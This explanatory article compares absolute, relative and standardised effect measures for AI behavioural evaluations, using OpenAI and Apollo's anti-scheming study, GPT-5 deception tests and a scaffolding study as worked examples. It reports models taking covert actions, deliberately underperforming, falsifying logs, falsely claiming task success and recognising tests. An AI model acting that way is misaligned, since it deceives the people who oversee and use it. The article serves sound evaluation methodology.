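# Absolute differences, relative reductions and standardised effect sizes in behavioural evaluations of AI models

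## How one result becomes several numbers

A behavioural evaluation of an AI model tests what the model does rather than what it can do. Evaluators put the model in a situation where some unwanted behaviour is possible, such as lying about unfinished work or helping with a crime, and record how often the behaviour appears. One rate alone is hard to interpret, so most evaluations compare two conditions, such as a model before and after a round of safety training, an old model and its successor, or one model under two wordings of its instructions. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* includes a test of whether OpenAI's model GPT-5 would falsify a log. The model deceived in 3.4% of trials when its goal was weakly worded and in 21% when it was strongly worded.

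Evaluators run the model in both conditions on the same fixed set of prompts, which can be single questions, long conversations or simulated workplaces with files and tools. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an honest answer on one run and a false one on the next. Evaluators therefore often take several samples per prompt. A grader (a person, a fixed rule or another language model) then decides whether each response shows the behaviour. OpenAI used a simple form of this design for GPT-5.5. The company took conversations typical of recent use of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply, and labelled the results automatically.

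When the grader's answer is yes or no, the result compares two proportions. The harm rate is the share of trials in which the grader finds the behaviour. In the comparison condition, before the change under test, it is called the baseline rate, written p0; after the change it is p1. Depending on the design, a trial may be a prompt, a sampled response, a conversation or a whole run of many steps. Where graders score responses on a scale, researchers often use a standardised difference such as Cohen's d. Cohen's h is the equivalent for proportions, but yes-or-no results can be reported in several ways even without standardised measures.

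### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of whether training can stop a model from scheming, which they defined as covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Models at the time did not pursue such goals coherently enough to study directly, so the researchers counted covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

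*Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how researchers trained o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they act. The researchers first gave the models a short written set of principles against deception and collected runs in which a model both behaved well and reasoned from the principles. They then trained the models on those runs with the principles removed, and followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded the models only for their actions. Each training environment paired a task with a rule, and the model could finish the task only by secretly breaking the rule. The researchers wanted it to decline and report the conflict. To keep the models from learning to refuse everything, they added near-identical environments in which the model could finish the task honestly.

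The tests were much broader than the training. The 26 evaluations contained more than 180 environments, built independently of the researchers who made the training environments. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the evaluations tested for sabotage, cheating on the scoring of a task and deliberate underperformance, in settings from software engineering to game theory. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe several of the environments in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In one, the model takes a test after learning that it may lose its abilities or its deployment if it scores highly. In another, it is given an impossible programming task, and the evaluators check whether it falsely claims success when it submits the work. The baseline varied considerably between environments, so a single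 rate for the whole suite combines very different results. The released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples of the underperformance test and in 0.7% of samples of a log-falsification test.

Every environment had a yes-or-no criterion that the model's action alone could satisfy, but a confused model sometimes met it by accident. Hobbhahn explained that about six staff therefore spent several full days reading the reasoning behind every flagged run, and counted only those in which the model had plainly stated an intention to deceive. He guessed that a less conservative count might double every rate.

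On the strict count, o3 took covert actions in 13% of trials before the training and 0.4% after. The rate for o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. OpenAI described each as a roughly 30-fold reduction.

### Six measures from two rates

At the published rates, the original o3 would take a covert action in 130 of 1,000 trials, and the trained version in 4 of 1,000.

Subtraction gives the absolute difference:

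absolute difference = p0 − p1 = 0.13 − 0.004 = 0.126

That is a difference of 12.6 percentage points (the unit for differences between two percentages), or 126 fewer covert actions per 1,000 trials. Medical statisticians, who supply most of this vocabulary, call this the risk difference.

Division gives the risk ratio, and one minus the risk ratio gives the relative reduction:

risk ratio = p1 / p0 = 0.004 / 0.13 = 0.031

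relative reduction = 1 − p1 / p0 = 0.97, or 97%

The inverse of the same ratio is a fall of about 32-fold, which OpenAI rounded to 30. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) sort measures of effect into differences, for which 0 means no effect, and ratios, for which 1 means no effect. Ratios are not evenly spaced around 1. A halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) should cancel out, but their simple average is 1.25. Statisticians therefore usually analyse the logarithms of ratios.

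The odds ratio compares odds instead of proportions. The odds of an event are the number of trials in which it occurs divided by the number in which it doesn't. For the original o3, the odds are 130 to 870, or 0.149, and for the trained model they are 4 to 996, or 0.0040.

odds ratio = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] = 0.0040 / 0.149 = 0.027

The odds of an event are close to its proportion when the event is rare, but much larger when it is common. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, illustrates this with caffeine trials. Five people out of 65 had a headache, a proportion of 0.077 and odds of 0.083, while 130 people out of 165 were still awake, a proportion of 0.79 and odds of 3.71. Covert actions are rare enough in both conditions that the odds ratio of 0.027 is close to the risk ratio of 0.031.

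One can also count the trials that went well. The safe-response ratio, which medical papers call the survival ratio, is the risk ratio for trials without the behaviour:

safe-response ratio = (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) = 0.996 / 0.87 = 1.14

The trained o3 gave 14% more safe responses than the original. This 14% improvement and the 97% reduction describe the same 2,000 trials, and they differ because a ratio of proportions depends on which outcome is counted. Cochrane (2022) warns that the risk ratio changes when an analyst counts the absence of an event instead of its presence, while the odds ratio and the absolute difference are stable. More precisely, the absolute difference changes sign and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal (here 37 instead of 0.027), but the size of the effect stays the same. The odds ratio equals the risk ratio for unsafe responses divided by the ratio for safe responses,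 here 0.031 / 1.14 = 0.027.

This matters because developers often publish safe shares. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about 466 violations per million. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, the safe share was 0.985 for o3 and 0.995 for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The safe-response ratio is 1.01, a gain of 1% that looks small, but the failure rate fell from 1.5% to 0.5%, a reduction of two thirds.

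The last measure turns the absolute difference into a number of trials:

number needed to treat = 1 / (p0 − p1) = 1 / 0.126 = 7.9

*Fundamental Statistics* gives the convention of rounding up, which makes the figure 8. In medicine, this is the number of patients doctors must treat for one additional patient to benefit. For o3, it means the training prevented one covert action for every 8 trials of the kind in the test suite. When a change worsens the outcome, the same calculation gives a number needed to harm. The stronger wording in the GPT-5 log test raised deception by 17.6 percentage points, or one extra deceptive trial in every 6.

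Every covert action counts equally in all six figures. OpenAI noted that rare but serious failures remained after the training, and no figure calculated from p0 and p1 measures how serious they were.

### The result that reverses the order

The researchers also tested the training's effect on Chat Deception, an internal OpenAI evaluation made of conversations representative of real traffic. Its prompts might lead a model to deceive, for example by claiming to have fixed a user's code when it had not. The training reduced deception on this evaluation from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement whether the model was o3 or o4-mini.

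| Measure | Formula | Covert actions, o3 (13% to 0.4%) | Covert actions, o4-mini (8.7% to 0.3%) | Chat Deception (31.4% to 14.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | p0 − p1 | 12.6 points | 8.4 points | 17.2 points |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.45 |
| Relative reduction | 1 − p1 / p0 | 97% | 97% | 55% |
| Odds ratio | odds after / odds before | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Safe-response ratio | (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
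| Number needed to treat | 1 / (p0 − p1) | 8 | 12 | 6 |

Whether the training did more against covert actions or against deception in chat depends on the measure. The relative reduction is larger for covert actions, at 97% against 55%, and the odds ratio gives the same order. The absolute difference is larger for Chat Deception, where deception fell by 17.2 percentage points, compared with a fall of 12.6 points in o3's covert actions. The safe-response ratio and the number needed to treat also show a larger effect on Chat Deception. This reversal holds against either model's covert-action result, so it does not matter here which of the two models produced the chat result.

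OpenAI wrote of Chat Deception that it did not yet fully understand why a larger reduction was not observed, and named the models' awareness of being tested as one possible factor. This question arises only if the reductions are compared in relative terms. In percentage points, the chat reduction was the larger of the two, and the question would be why the covert-action reduction was smaller. OpenAI also cautioned that the two results are not directly comparable because Chat Deception uses a different methodology, and the same caution applies to every row of the table. A covert-action trial is a run of perhaps five to ten steps with tools, while the chat evaluation is about replies to users, so "one in 8" and "one in 6" do not share a unit. Neither order is good evidence that the training worked better in one setting than in the other, but the two results do show that the choice of measure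 can determine which reduction looks larger, even before differences in methodology are considered.

The reason for the reversal is a short identity:

absolute difference = baseline rate × relative reduction

The absolute difference is 13% × 0.97 = 12.6 points for o3 and 31.4% × 0.55 = 17.2 points for Chat Deception. The chat difference is larger because its baseline was 2.4 times as high, although its relative reduction was only a little over half as large. The absolute difference also can't exceed the baseline. Even if the training had eliminated covert actions in o3 completely, the difference would have been 13 points, still less than 17.2. To match o3's relative reduction, the chat rate would have had to fall to about 1%, a drop of more than 30 points.

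A baseline rate depends as much on the prompts as on the model. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI reports that an automated monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses in conversations representative of real use. The same model deceived in 47% of cases when evaluators gave it coding tasks with a hidden obstacle, 61% when its browsing tools were broken, and 87% when they asked about images they had removed. Evaluators can therefore get a large absolute difference by choosing prompts that make the old model misbehave. They may do this in good faith, since they have good reason to look for situations in which models fail.

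Sometimes, though, the tests fall in the same order on every measure. For gpt-5-thinking, the corresponding four rates were 2.1%, 17%, 11% and 9%. The absolute differences were 2.7, 30, 50 and 78 points, the relative reductions were 56%, 64%, 82% and 90%, and the other measures follow the same order. For two tests to change order between measures, one must have a higher baseline and a smaller relative reduction than the other, in the right proportions.

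Those proportions can depend on the grader. If Hobbhahn's guess is right, a looser count would double both of o3's rates, to 26% and 0.8%. The relative reduction would stay at 97%, but the absolute difference would rise to 25.2 points, well above the 17.2 of Chat Deception, and the reversal would disappear. An increase of about 37% in both rates would be enough to remove it. His guess was a rough remark in a talk, and a looser count might not raise the two rates equally, so this calculation is only an illustration. Still, the order by absolute difference depends partly on how much proof of intent the researchers required.

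The relative figures are sensitive to rounding. A published 0.4% can stand for anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, so the fold reduction for o3 could be anywhere from 29 to 37, while the absolute difference stays close to 12.6 points. The rounded figures are therefore too imprecise to show whether o3 or o4-mini had the greater relative reduction.

A writer can also make a change in a small rate look either minor or large. Apollo Research put the trained o4-mini through further training on ordinary skills such as coding, and its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo called this a slight degradation and noted that the rate was still far below the original 8.7%. The increase is half a percentage point, or one more covert action in every 200 trials, but it also makes the rate 2.7 times as high as before. A critic of the training could lead with that multiple and be just as accurate.

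The usual advice in medicine is to report both relative and absolute figures. *Clinically useful measures of effect in binary analyses of randomized trials* recommends giving the risk ratio and relative reduction together with the risk difference and number needed to treat, and cautions that the odds ratio is not a substitute for the risk ratio. Publishing p0 and p1 is enough, because readers can compute all of these measures from them. They cannot recover p0 and p1 from a relative reduction alone. OpenAI, for example, reported that in early tests on live traffic, sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user) fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, but did not give the underlying rates with these figures. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the change removed sycophancy from one reply in five or one in five hundred.

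Even when a table reports every measure, an abstract, a press report or a ranking of training methods usually has room for only one figure, and most readers will remember that one. *Number Needed to Treat (or Harm)* holds that absolute measures are more meaningful for rational decisions, which is plausible for a company deciding whether to use o3 for tasks like those in the tests. A researcher choosing between two training methods may care more about whether the effect would hold at another baseline, and a 12.6-point reduction cannot carry over unchanged to a test where the model misbehaves only 5% of the time to begin with.

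## The case for absolute differences

A company that deploys a model needs to know how much harm a change prevents. If each use counts as one trial, the expected harm averted is a product:

harm averted = number of uses × absolute difference × severity

Severity is the average harm from one occurrence of the behaviour, in whatever unit the company chooses. The evaluation measures only the failure rate. Suppose one mitigation halves a failure rate of 2% and another halves a rate of 0.02%. Both are relative reductions of 50%, but the first lowers the rate by 1 percentage point and prevents 10,000 failures per million uses, while the second lowers it by 0.01 points and prevents 100. For the same number of uses, the two mitigations avert the same harm only if the rarer failure is 100 times as severe.

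The Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting the findings* (2017) cites Steve Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz of the Dartmouth Institute for Health Policy & Clinical Practice, who compare a relative reduction given alone to a 50%-off coupon that may apply to a diamond necklace or to a pack of chewing gum.

Percentage points also let a company weigh one effect of a change against another. Suppose a filter cuts harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% of all requests but raises needless refusals from 5% to 8%. Per million requests, it prevents 5,000 harmful replies and causes 30,000 needless refusals, so it is worth having if a harmful reply is more than six times as bad as a needless refusal. The relative changes alone, a 50% fall in harmful replies and a 60% rise in needless refusals, are not enough to calculate that threshold.

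### Three philosophical arguments

The philosophers of medicine Sprenger and Stegenga (2017) give the fullest defence of absolute measures in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*. They argue from cognitive bias, decision theory and the nature of causal strength.

Sprenger and Stegenga's argument from cognitive bias concerns a mistake they call the reference class fallacy. In the Helsinki Heart Study, a five-year trial of a drug against heart disease, the rate of cardiac disease was about 4.1% without the drug and 2.7% with it, a relative reduction of 34% and an absolute difference of 1.4 percentage points. A reader who sees "34%" may conclude that a third of all patients benefit, when the figure refers only to those who would otherwise have become ill. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the anti-scheming study, where the 97% reduction in o3's covert actions applies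 only to the 130 trials in 1,000 in which the original model misbehaved. The strength of this argument depends on how readers interpret such figures, and Sprenger and Stegenga cite experiments in which doctors and patients overestimated the benefits of treatments described in relative terms.

Their decision-theoretic argument does not depend on anyone making a mistake. They compare the expected utility of two treatments, given what each costs and how much the outcome matters. For a mitigation, let h be the harm from one failure and c the cost of applying the mitigation to one use. Without it, the expected loss per use is p0 × h. With it, the expected loss is p1 × h + c. The mitigation is therefore worth applying when

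p0 − p1 > c / h

Only the absolute difference appears on the left. To put the relative reduction there, one has to multiply it by the baseline rate:

p0 × relative reduction > c / h

Suppose the mitigation costs a thousandth as much per use as a failure does, so that the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. Halving a 2% failure rate reduces it by 1 point, which is ten times the threshold, while halving a 0.02% rate reduces it by 0.01 points, a tenth of the threshold. Someone who knows the costs and the 50% reduction, but not the baseline, cannot decide whether to use the mitigation. The number needed to treat is as useful for this decision as the absolute difference, because the mitigation is worthwhile if it prevents at least one failure per 1,000 uses.

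The proof is sound, but it assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, that only one yes-or-no outcome matters, and that its severity is known. Sprenger and Stegenga acknowledge that costs and utilities may be unknown or disputed. They also treat the frequencies in a trial as the probabilities that the decision-maker faces, which they call a significant idealisation. The idealisation is larger for AI evaluations, where evaluators often choose prompts because they provoke failures.

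The argument from causal strength has two parts, and the first is about chains of causes. Suppose a warning in the prompt raises the share of runs in which a model checks its work from 40% to 70%, and the model falsely reports success in 20% of unchecked runs and 10% of checked ones. If the warning works only through checking, the two differences multiply (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03), so false reports fall by 3 points, from 16% to 13%. Risk ratios don't combine this way. The ratios for the two links are 1.75 and 0.5, and the overall ratio is 0.81. If the warning had raised checking from 20% to 35%, each link would have had the same ratio, but the overall ratio would have been 0.92.

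The other part concerns irrelevant additions to an outcome. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack from 4% to 2% and has no effect on migraine, which 10% of patients have independently. The risk of having both falls from 0.4% to 0.2%, so the risk ratio is still 0.5, while the absolute difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.2. Sprenger and Stegenga regard the constant ratio as misleading, since the drug does nothing for migraine. This is their least persuasive point, because a constant ratio is often useful. If a model's bad advice does harm only when a user acts on it, and the mitigation doesn't affect whether users act, then halving the bad advice halves the harm whatever the share of users who act.

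### Mitigations from different tests

The decision-theoretic proof covers a choice between a treatment and the control condition of the same trial. Jäntgen (2023), in *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making*, accepts it for that case with one small exception. If both options cost the same, the risk ratio is enough, because the decision-maker only needs to know which option is better. But people often choose between treatments from separate trials, and the proof fails there because the decision-maker needs the difference between the two treatments' final rates, which neither trial's absolute difference provides.

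A decision-maker who knows both baselines can calculate the difference in final rates from either absolute differences or risk ratios, while one who knows nothing about the baselines cannot calculate it from either. Absolute differences have an advantage when the decision-maker knows that the baselines are equal but not what they are. Subtracting one absolute difference from the other then gives the difference in final rates, which the risk ratios alone do not determine.

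Relative reductions alone do not show which of two training methods to buy. Suppose one method cuts failures by 60% and another by 50%, from the same unknown baseline. The 60% method costs more, and is worth the extra money only if it prevents at least one more failure per 100 uses than the other. If the baseline failure rate is 20%, it prevents two more per 100 uses, but if the rate is 5%, it prevents only 0.5 more.

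Jäntgen concludes that absolute measures are never worse than relative ones for such decisions and sometimes better, but also that publishing the underlying rates always works. Jäntgen suggests that medical researchers could make baselines comparable by using the same control treatment across trials. AI developers can do this more easily by starting from the same model and running the same prompts. If two developers use different test suites, a 10-point improvement on one and a 7-point improvement on the other do not show which model to prefer. Stegenga (2022), in *Red herrings about relative measures*, said he would welcome limits of this kind on his earlier conclusions.

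### Separating the effect from the baseline

A test suite usually mixes prompts on which the old model often failed with prompts on which it rarely did. Ideally, a summary of the mitigation's effect would depend on what the mitigation does, not on how the old model's failures were spread across the prompts. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) considered measures whose overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values, which excludes the odds ratio. They proved that, among these measures, only the absolute difference can meet this ideal in general, both within subgroups and overall.

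If half the prompts in a suite are about coding and half about medicine, a mitigation that lowers the failure rate by 5 points on coding and 1 point on medicine lowers the overall rate by 3 points, whatever the two baselines were. If it instead multiplies the coding rate by 0.5 and the medical rate by 0.9, the overall risk ratio depends on the baselines. It is 0.70 when both baselines are 20%, but 0.52 when they are 38% for coding and 2% for medicine. The overall baseline is 20% in both cases and the mitigation has the same relative effect on each kind of prompt, yet the overall relative reduction rises from 30% to 48%. In general, the overall risk ratio weights each subgroup's ratio by its size and baseline, while the overall difference weights each subgroup's difference only by its size.

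The choice of measure affects how much adjustment is needed to apply a result to a different mix of prompts. Colnet and colleagues show that the absolute difference requires adjusting only for features that change the size of the effect. The other measures generally also require adjusting for features that change the baseline.

Their theorem is more limited for yes-or-no outcomes, the usual kind in behavioural evaluations. A rate must stay between 0 and 100%, so the separation holds only for baselines that leave room for the effect, and there are fewer such baselines for larger effects.

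A deeper limit is that the theorem covers only effects whose size in points does not depend on the baseline, and it gives no reason to think that real interventions have such effects. Colnet and colleagues give the counterexample of Russian roulette, in which one player in six dies. A trial could compare players with people who don't play and count all deaths over the next 28 days. Among people who would otherwise all survive, the game would raise mortality by 16.7 points. Among people so ill that 60% would die anyway, it would raise it by only 6.7 points, because the game can add deaths only among the remaining 40%. The safe-response ratio (here, the ratio of survival rates) would be 5/6 in both groups.

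More generally, they show that within a subgroup the risk ratio isolates the effect of a change that only prevents the outcome, and the safe-response ratio isolates the effect of one that only causes it. In their example of stroke treatment, the risk ratio stays constant between low-risk and high-risk patients. So the theorem is a good reason to prefer differences when averaging over a mixed set of prompts, but it gives little reason to expect a 3-point difference on one test to be 3 points on the next.

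### A study built on percentage points

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied these methods from clinical trials to an AI evaluation. The study tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that organises its work into several steps. Gringras ran six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of requests that only look dangerous. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model can reason and call simple tools before it answers. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored runs.

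Across all pooled results, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct prompting and 68.6% with the map-reduce scaffold. The scaffold thus lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, or one extra failure in every 14 trials. Gringras also reported an odds ratio of 0.64, but used the absolute difference as the measure relevant to deployment.

The figure of one extra failure in 14 depends on the mix of benchmarks, so it can't be read directly as a forecast for a company that uses map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.4 points on truthfulness and 8.3 on bias, raised them by 6.7 on the handling of requests, and barely changed them on sycophancy. The pooled figure gives the larger benchmarks more weight. Weighting the four equally would reduce the loss to 5.2 points, or one extra failure in 19.

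Much of the loss may also come from the tests. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions from the truthfulness and bias benchmarks. Four of five models then recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. Gringras writes that the 7.3-point loss is real for anyone who runs these benchmarks with map-reduce, but does not straightforwardly reflect a decline in underlying safety. An absolute difference belongs in the expected-harm formula only if the measured failures would also occur in use.

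### Equivalence and its margin

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant, meaning chance alone was unlikely to produce them. With tens of thousands of runs, however, even an effect too small to matter can be significant. A serious effect can also fail to reach significance when there are only a few dozen runs, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a change is safe.

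In equivalence testing, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true effect is at least that large, and the researcher claims equivalence only if the data rule this out in both directions. This requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin. Gringras set the margin at 2 points before collecting the data, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both met the criterion.

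Both would have failed with a margin of 1 point, so the researcher has to fix the margin in advance. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Gringras wrote that most safety evaluations don't seem to distinguish "no significant difference" from "no meaningful difference".

A margin in percentage points translates directly into expected harm. A 2-point margin allows up to 20,000 extra failures per million uses. A company might accept that many needless refusals, but surely not that many cases of helping with a serious crime. Gringras points out that the same margin also means different things at different baselines. Losing 2 points raises the failure rate from 30% to 32% for a model that is safe in 70% of trials, but doubles it from 2% to 4% for a model that is safe in 98%.

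For this reason, Gringras repeated the test on each benchmark separately, and only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed. The multi-agent scaffold passed on only one benchmark. It lowered the bias score by 7.6 points, and raised truthfulness by 4.1 points and sycophancy resistance by 2.1. These effects largely cancelled out in the pooled figure.

Pooling over models hid even larger shifts. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, from 33.8% to 34.2%. But the share fell 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The pooled figure would be of little use to a company that deploys only one of the five models. Averages of ratios can also hide opposite effects, but differences are so convenient to average that it is easy to look no further.

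Which of these two shifts is larger also depends on the measure. Llama 4's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 89.0% to 70.2%, while Opus's rose from 51.0% to 67.8%. Llama 4's shift is larger in percentage points (18.8 against 16.8), but Opus's is larger relative to its baseline rate (33% against 21%).

### Small baselines

The most common complaint about absolute differences is that they make every mitigation of a rare failure look weak, because the reduction cannot exceed the baseline failure rate. Eliminating all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's estimated harassment violations, for example, would improve the rate by less than 0.05 points.

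Hoefer and Krauss (2021), in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, raised a version of this objection against Stegenga and argued that researchers should report both kinds of measure. In their example, a vaccine with few or no known side effects cuts the risk of a rare but very bad outcome by 80%, a reduction of only 1.2 percentage points. They held that patients are more likely to accept the vaccine if they hear the relative figure. Stegenga replied that if the vaccine really has no downsides, 1.2 points is enough to show that taking it is rational. If it does have downsides, patients need the absolute figure to weigh them against the benefit. He thought that using the larger number to persuade patients infringes their ability to decide for themselves.

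The reply is logically sound. An improvement of 0.01 percentage points looks negligible because the number leaves out severity and scale. If the failure is help with a weapon that could kill thousands, preventing 100 cases per million uses matters a great deal, and the expected-harm formula reflects that. The remedy is to report events per million and state how bad each one is. However, the reply relies heavily on the severity term, which evaluators rarely estimate and which is hardest to estimate for the rarest and worst failures. A reader who sees only "0.01 points" in a table of results will probably overlook it.

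Equivalence margins can also allow large relative increases when the baseline is small. If a dangerous behaviour occurs in 0.5% of trials, it could become five times as common and still fall within the margin of 2 percentage points in Gringras's study. A company that would tolerate no more than 50 extra cases per million uses would need a margin of 0.005 points, which is 400 times as strict.

The objection is stronger when the aim is to judge the mitigation itself. Suppose a model fails 8% of the time, and a company has two filters, each of which blocks half of the failures that reach it. The first filter installed lowers the failure rate by 4 percentage points, and the second lowers it by only 2. The 2-point figure is the right one for deciding whether to pay for the second filter, because it measures what that filter would add. But it would mislead a researcher who wants to know which filter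 is better, since the two are equally good and differ only in the order of installation.

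## The case for relative reductions

The two filters that each block half of the failures have the same risk ratio, 0.5, in either order. The ratios multiply, so together the filters let through 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the original failures, whatever the starting rate.

A relative reduction can be as large at low failure rates as at high ones. Suppose a developer halves its model's failure rate in each of five releases, from 8% to 0.25%. The absolute reduction shrinks from 4 percentage points in the first release to 0.25 in the last, while the relative reduction is 50% every time. The relative figure also suits a developer whose product is growing. If use doubles between releases, the failure rate must halve to keep the number of failures constant, whether the rate starts at 8% or 0.5%.

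### Predicting the rate at a new baseline

An evaluation measures the absolute difference on the evaluators' prompts, not in a company's own use of the model. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on absolute differences in medicine because of the same problem. A doctor who knows a patient's risk both with and without treatment doesn't need a published difference, and one who knows only the risk without treatment can use the published difference only if it stays the same across groups of patients. Huitfeldt and colleagues therefore consider stability the most important reason for choosing a measure.

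If the risk ratio is stable, the prediction takes one multiplication:

predicted rate = baseline rate in use × risk ratio

Suppose o3 took covert actions in 0.1% of ordinary uses. Applying the anti-scheming training's risk ratio of 0.031 gives a rate of about 0.003%, or about 970 fewer covert actions per million uses. The company can use this absolute difference directly to estimate the harm averted, but the estimate is reliable only if the ratio measured in the tests also holds in ordinary use.

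Colnet and colleagues illustrate a stable risk ratio with trial data on blood-pressure drugs and strokes over five years. Without treatment, 20% of patients at moderate risk and 1.5% of those at mild risk had a stroke. Treatment lowered these rates to 12% and 0.9%, a risk ratio of 0.6 in both groups. The absolute difference was 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group and 0.6 in the mild-risk group, so the number of patients needed to treat to prevent one stroke was 13 and 167, respectively.

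A doctor who had seen only the moderate-risk results could have used the ratio to predict the mild-risk results correctly. Subtracting the moderate-risk difference of 8 points from 1.5% would have given a negative rate. Subtracting the mild-risk difference of 0.6 points from 20% would have given 19.4%, far above the actual 12%. Colnet and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, so the example illustrates a constant ratio but is weak evidence that the ratio was exactly constant.

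Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, describe a similar pattern for statins, which cut the risk of heart attacks and other vascular events by about 20% across a wide range of baselines. This lowers a ten-year risk of 1% by 0.2 percentage points, and a ten-year risk of 20% by 4 percentage points. Root and Smeeth use the example to argue that absolute figures are more informative for the patient. But a doctor who knows the relative reduction can calculate the absolute reduction for each patient from their baseline risk, and could not calculate one patient's absolute reduction from the other's without it.

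Larger surveys of medical trials also favour ratios. A meta-analysis combines several trials of the same treatment, and statisticians can estimate how much of the variation between the trials' results is beyond chance. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Turner and Higgins, 2015) covered 3,873 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes and found that risk differences were the least consistent measure, while risk ratios and odds ratios were about equally consistent. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) found the same in 64,929 meta-analyses. The share of variation beyond chance was noticeably higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of them, and noticeably lower in only 10% to 15%.

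These comparisons are less decisive than their size suggests. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that the standard tests for inconsistency are more sensitive for some measures than for others, and Zhao and colleagues offer their result only as supporting evidence. Both surveys also used the same Cochrane database, so they are not independent. They do make it likely that ratios carry over better than differences from one medical setting to another, but they give no reason to prefer the risk ratio to the odds ratio, and neither survey covers AI systems.

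A report can lead with the ratio and still give the absolute figures. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, advise reviewers to apply the relative effect to the baseline of each recognisable risk group and report the resulting absolute differences. An AI developer could do the same for coding, medical advice and companionship if it knew the baseline rate for each.

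### Blocking failures and adding triggers

A constant ratio can follow from the way an intervention works. Suppose a mitigation blocks a fixed share q of the harmful acts that would otherwise have occurred, and does nothing else. The remaining share is 1 − q, so

p1 = (1 − q) × p0

risk ratio = p1 / p0 = 1 − q

The baseline cancels out. If q is 0.5, the mitigation lowers a rate of 8% to 4% and a rate of 1% to 0.5%.

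Now suppose a manipulation, such as a sentence in the prompt that urges the model to succeed at any cost, adds a new trigger for the behaviour. The trigger works with probability b in every trial, independently of the model's other reasons for misbehaving. A trial stays safe only if the model would have behaved well anyway and the trigger also fails to work:

1 − p1 = (1 − p0) × (1 − b)

p1 = 1 − (1 − p0) × (1 − b)

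Dividing the first line by 1 − p0 gives a safe-response ratio of 1 − b at every baseline. Russian roulette has this structure, with b equal to one sixth. The risk ratio, by contrast, varies enormously. With b = 0.10:

| Measure | Baseline rate 1% | Baseline rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with the trigger | 10.9% | 55% |
| Risk ratio | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Absolute difference | 9.9 points | 5 points |
| Safe-response ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 |

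An evaluator who tested the manipulation only at the 1% baseline could truthfully report an 11-fold increase in harm. Applying that ratio to a 5% baseline would give a predicted rate of about 55%, but the true rate would be 14.5%. Applying it to a 50% baseline would give 545%, which is impossible.

### Sheps's rule

In 1958 the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed that researchers should compare the numbers of failures if an intervention lowers the risk, and the numbers of successes if it raises the risk. She held that the right denominator is the number of "persons who could have been affected" (quoted by Colnet and colleagues). Huitfeldt (2023), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, reconstructs her reasoning from two examples. A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise have caught polio. Provided the vaccine never causes the disease, the relative reduction in cases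 is the share of those people whom it protects. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have survived. Provided smoking never saves anyone, the relative fall in survival is the share of those people whom it kills, while the percentage increase in deaths has no such meaning.

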